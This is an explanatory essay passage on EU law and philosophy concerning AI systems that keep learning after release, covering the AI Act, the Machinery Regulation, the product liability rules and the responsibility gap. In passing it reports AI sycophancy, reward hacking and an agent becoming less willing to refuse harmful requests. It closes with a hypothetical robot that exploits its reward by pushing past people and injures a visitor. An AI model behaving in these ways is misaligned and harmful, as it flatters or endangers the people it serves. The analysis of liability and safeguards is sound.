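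Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or alter its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) adds that changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

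Suppose the provider of a hiring tool documents that it will retrain the tool every month and that the tool's accuracy will stay between 85% and 92%. A monthly update with an accuracy of 88% is then a planned change. If accuracy falls to 78%, or the provider starts using the tool to decide promotions, the tool probably needs a new assessment. A provider could try to avoid reassessment by predicting a very wide range, so the effectiveness of this rule depends heavily on how strictly the assessor examines the original plan.

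Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any that remain. The hiring tool could have this problem because it learns how well people perform only if the company hires them. If it wrongly rejects graduates of one college, it gets no evidence that it was wrong. A test on past hires would miss the error for the same reason.

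These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

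Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new units if the design stays materially the same. This gives companies a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer. It is unclear whether a system that has been learning for two years still has the same design.

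### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union regulates robots and other machines under a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and another covers machines with such systems built in.

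Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term might cover only systems that learn after release, or also those that finished learning before it. Suppose a manufacturer trains a camera system to stop a saw when it detects a hand, then freezes the system before release. It may not need an outside assessment under the narrow reading, but it does under the broad one, even though its behaviour will not change once it is in a factory.

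Under the regulation's Annex III, self-evolving machines must not act outside their defined task and area of movement, whatever they learn, and it must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe. A fixed area of movement limits where a robot can go even if nobody has tested its latest update, but it does not prevent the robot from becoming clumsier inside that area.

The Digital Omnibus also took machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP says manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on accuracy, feedback loops and monitoring after sale. For about a year and a half before then, adaptive robots will come under the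 Machinery Regulation's existing provisions on self-evolving behaviour.

### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on models that stop learning before approval, which the FAA calls learned AI. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued guidance on machine learning that covers only models frozen at approval. An airline can then fly with the version the regulator examined, and any later version goes through its own approval. Freezing keeps a model from changing between approvals, but its performance can still decline when conditions change.

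The update tests described above would not suit a controller like the X-15's MH-96, because nobody can collect 2,000 test cases between one adjustment and the next. A regulator would have to approve the learning rule itself and limits on the gains it can reach, and review evidence of how the rule behaves when sensors or tail surfaces fail. This is easier for NASA's rocket controller, which has a fixed baseline and a bounded adaptive part, than for a controller that can set any gain.

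The Digital Omnibus may bring the EU's aviation rules closer to its other AI rules. When the Commission adopts new rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including the one on feedback loops.

### Which problems the rules address

The three sets of rules for planned change cover different parts of the statistical problem.

| Problem | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act | EU Machinery Regulation |
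|---|---|---|---|
| One test gives a wrong result | Acceptance criteria set in advance | Accuracy requirements, but no set confidence level | Outside assessment before sale, but no set confidence level |
| Errors add up over many updates | Only if the plan limits them | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Small losses accumulate | Yes, if the criteria stay tied to the original targets | Partly, because the initial assessment remains the reference | Partly, through fixed limits on task and movement |
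| Future use differs from the tests | Depends on the plan's test data and monitoring | Feedback loops and monitoring | Partly, because the machine must remain correctable |

The second row is the weakest, though a manufacturer could fill the gap under any of these rules. If the hospital robot's maker expects 12 updates before the next outside review, it could set δ at 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each. Each update would then need 3,045 test deliveries instead of 1,665, but the chance of any harmful update getting through before the review would be at most 5%, if deliveries still resembled those in the tests.

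## Behaviour the designers did not foresee, and who is responsible

Approval rules cannot prevent every accident. When a learning system causes damage, its maker may say that nobody anticipated it, which can mean several things, some of them much better excuses than others.

### Four meanings of "unanticipated"

Behaviour may be unanticipated in any of these senses:

- Nobody predicted it in detail.
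- Nobody could have predicted even the kind of behaviour, given what people knew at the time.
- The designers did not intend it.
- The tests before release did not cover it.

Suppose a chess program wins a game with a queen sacrifice that its programmers would never have found. They did not predict the move, but they anticipated it in every other sense. They expected the program to find strong moves that they would miss, they intended it to win, and they had tested how often it won. In other cases, a different combination of these senses applies.

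| Behaviour | Predicted in detail? | Predictable in kind? | Intended? | Covered by tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program finds a winning sacrifice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mail filter blocks one particular good message | No | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the error rate |
| ChatGPT flatters its users in April 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| A coding agent refuses fewer harmful requests after making notes on ordinary repairs | No | Doubtful before 2025 | No | Not if the tests leave out the notes |

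Nobody predicts in detail what a model with billions of weights will do, so "we could not have predicted this" is true of nearly everything such a system does and is not much of an excuse. A gap in the tests is not much of an excuse either, because the maker chose the tests, and a maker who tested less would have more gaps. Makers have a better excuse when nobody could have predicted even the kind of harm, but only until that kind of harm becomes known. Once Shao and colleagues had published their results on agents that save notes, anyone selling such an agent had a reason to check for the same effect.

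### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage could do only what people told it to do. A related view is that machines can never surprise anyone. Turing (1950) attributed that view to the mistaken assumption that people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know it, when working them out can take a lot of effort.

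Alan Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict how it would answer a number they had not tried. The program did not learn, and Turing knew every instruction in it. A machine that learns nothing can therefore still be unpredictable in detail, at least to people who see only its answers.

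Turing expected even the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they already determine everything it will do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed while less ambitious rules change, and he suggested a parallel with the US Constitution.

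The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more alarmed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to checkers programs that had learned to beat their own programmers, and concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but thought they might do so too late to act, just as a driver who sees a wall may not be able to stop the car before hitting it.

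Wiener also worried about machines being given the wrong purpose. If a factory's control system is set to maximise its output of bottles, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that when a machine is too fast for anyone to interfere, people had better be sure that its purpose is one "which we really desire". Anyone could have predicted this kind of failure, but the owner did not intend it or notice it in time.

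Samuel, whose checkers program was the best-known example, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

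Samuel's reply concerns intention, so it does not answer Wiener. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner because it does exactly what its programmer specified. Samuel also used the word "intention" very broadly. The weights in his program followed from his rules, but he had to run the program to find out what they were. If everything that follows from a programmer's rules counts as intended, then Samuel also intended his program to get worse at beating strong players after practising against weak ones.

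His claim about what goes in is also difficult to apply to systems that learn after release, because the programmer is no longer the only person putting things in. Strangers on Twitter had put in much of what Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation. He also remarked that in 1952 Wiener had underestimated computers, thinking they could not store and process information. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but most of them did not learn in use, so their record was weak evidence about machines that do.

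### An argument that sometimes nobody is responsible

If the makers of a machine neither predicted nor intended what it did, it may seem unfair to blame them. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn in use will cause some harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
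2. The maker of a machine that keeps learning after release cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator often can't either.
4. For some of the harm these machines do, therefore, nobody is justly responsible.

The first premise comes from ordinary cases. If people use a candle properly and burn their house down, they are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use. In Matthias's view, the maker transfers control to the user by describing in an operating manual what the device will do.

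No manual can fully describe how a machine will behave if its behaviour changes in use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but not what the lift will do on a given afternoon. The lift also has to make mistakes, because it finds better policies by trying them out. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him.

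To support the third premise, Matthias points out that nobody could supervise a system controlling 16 lifts in a 90-floor building as it makes its decisions. He adds that society can't realistically do without such machines, so the gap will keep growing.

### Replies to Matthias

One reply is that responsibility requires knowledge, but not knowledge of the particular accident. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible even without knowing which child might step into the road. In a footnote, Matthias supposes that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he dismisses this statistical knowledge as no guarantee against errors. Yet a company that sells 1,000 such lifts knows that about 30 of them will fall outside that range, and it can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. This is the sort of knowledge people need to be responsible for taking a risk.

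Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, and says there might not have been a safe system to sell instead. That may be true of the lift, but it is much less plausible for the robot dog, whose maker could have limited its speed indoors.

The reply is weaker when the maker took reasonable care and the harm was of a kind nobody could have predicted. If knowing that its product was unpredictable were enough to make the maker responsible, it would be to blame for every accident, whatever precautions it took. Matthias has a good case for these harms, but they are a small and changing set. Flattery, reward hacking, forgetting and notes that agents apply too widely were all surprises once, but a company releasing a learning system now should expect them.

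Control comes in degrees and several people can have some, but the second and third premises treat it as something a person either has or lacks. The maker of the robot dog chooses what it can learn, how fast it can run and whether its owner can reset it. The parents choose whether to leave it switched on around a toddler, and they may have seen it galloping over the past week. Neither the maker nor the parents control each step the dog takes, but they all have some control over it, as a manager does over an employee.

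A drawback of sharing control is that each person's share may be too small to justify much blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that more complex systems also make it harder to work out who was responsible. If a supplier labelled the data, another firm wrote the learning software and a shop changed the settings, each might reasonably say that its own part would have been harmless without the others.

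Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that a learning system might leave unfilled. Culpability, the main concern of Matthias's argument, is about who deserves blame. Moral accountability is about who can explain to the people affected why something happened, and public accountability is about whether officials and institutions can answer to citizens for it. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. The maker of the robot dog might not deserve blame for the first injury, but it would still owe the parents an explanation and have to act to prevent injuries by the other dogs.

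The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a responsibility gap, partly because people can be held responsible in several ways, which rarely all fail at once. That seems right for most cases, but parents who want somebody to admit wrongdoing may still feel that an explanation is a poor substitute.

People can also take on responsibility in advance. In many legal systems, an employer pays for harm employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If a robot maker knows from the start that it will have to pay for harm caused by what its products learn, it can raise the price, buy insurance, restrict the learning or decide not to sell. Making it pay afterwards is then much less unfair than Matthias suggests.

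Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a person can owe compensation without deserving blame. Separating the two makes his conclusion less alarming, because victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Peter Königs, another philosopher, asks why responsibility gaps would be so bad even if they do occur. One example in Matthias's own paper hardly seems bad at all. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. The injured child is a harder case, because his family should not have to bear the cost alone.

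### Who pays under EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless or could have foreseen the accident. The directive covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer.

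A product is defective if it is not as safe as people have a right to expect or as the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, already contained a clause on learning after deployment, and the final version also covers new features that a product acquires after sale. According to the directive's explanatory introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias, by contrast, thought a machine's unpredictability relieved its maker of responsibility.

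Manufacturers have traditionally been able to defend themselves by showing that a product was safe when they sold it, which would be a strong defence if a robot learned harmful behaviour later. Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through another company, and the defence does not cover software defects that arise in that period. Control in this sense is the ability to change the product, which is much less demanding than what Matthias meant by control, the ability to determine what the product does next.

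One defence comes close to his argument. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is what anybody could have known, so the defence doesn't help a company that hadn't read the research. It corresponds to harm that is unpredictable in kind, and the other three senses of "unanticipated" are no defence by themselves.

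The directive also covers only certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the injured child could claim under it but the executive who missed his meeting could not. Privacy violations and discrimination don't count by themselves either, although other laws may cover them. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

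The new rules apply to products that go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. Older products mostly stay under the 1985 rules. Products that change a great deal may be exceptions, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new and its introduction mentions modifications that come from continuous learning.

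Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An EU directive does not directly bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to sue under the older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### A robot that stops waiting at doorways

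Suppose a company starts selling a home robot in the spring of 2027, in a country that has adopted the directive. The robot carries laundry and tidies rooms, and it keeps learning in each home from a reward that falls by one point for every second a job takes. In one flat, the two adults always step aside when they meet it in a doorway. At first the robot waited for them to pass, which took about 20 seconds. It has since learned that it can get through in five seconds if it keeps moving.

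In 300 such meetings, the robot has never touched anyone. Then the mother of one of the adults comes to stay. She is unsteady on her feet and can't step aside in time, so the robot knocks her over and she breaks her wrist.

Nobody intended this accident or predicted it in detail, but this kind of accident was predictable because the reward penalised waiting but not coming close to people. There was also a feedback loop. The adults learned to move faster when the robot pushed, and because they moved, the robot learned that pushing was harmless.

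Tests could easily have missed it. Say that the company tried the robot in 500 homes before release, and that this habit develops in one home in 5,000. The chance that it would not have appeared in any of the trial homes is

(1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.90

or 90%. But if the company sells 100,000 robots, about 20 of them will develop the habit. The company could not have known which homes these would be, or perhaps that doorways would be the problem. It could have known that a rare habit was likely to turn up somewhere once it had sold robots to 200 times as many homes as it had tested.

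The company deserves some blame because it could have set a minimum distance from people that learning could not reduce, which is a simple and familiar precaution. The two adults had seen the robot pushing through doorways and may have found it convenient. Whether they deserve any blame depends largely on what they knew. If the manual explained that the robot learns from how people react to it, they should have thought about their visitor. Otherwise, they had no reason to think that stepping aside was teaching the robot anything.

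The mother's legal claim is simpler. She can sue the company even though she didn't buy the robot. The company might argue that the family taught the robot the habit, but the ability to pick up such habits is part of what the company sold, and the robot was still receiving updates. The adults' actions generally do not reduce what the company owes her, although her own carelessness might. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses that they cannot exclude or limit liability to injured people by contract, so a disclaimer in the purchase contract won't help the company either.

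Evidence may be her biggest problem. If the family resets the robot that evening, the habit disappears, and an inspector will find a robot that waits at every door. She needs a record of what the robot had learned by the time of the accident. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A company that saves a copy of each robot's learned state after a collision would make such cases easier to decide, including those where its robot was not at fault.

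Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the company could not update the robot, the company's control would have ended at the sale. The mother would then have to argue that the robot was already defective when it was sold because it could learn such a habit. That is a reasonable argument given what the directive says about learning. If one of the adults had installed another firm's navigation program without the company's approval, the company would not be responsible for that program merely because the robot could run it. The other firm might be liable instead.

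In the hardest version, the robot has the precaution it lacked before. It slows down, stays a metre away and waits, but the mother is so startled to see it that she trips and breaks her wrist. A court could well find that the robot was as safe as anyone has a right to expect, and she would then get nothing under the directive. Some European countries already run schemes that compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. The directive allows countries to set up similar schemes for learning machines but does not require them to.
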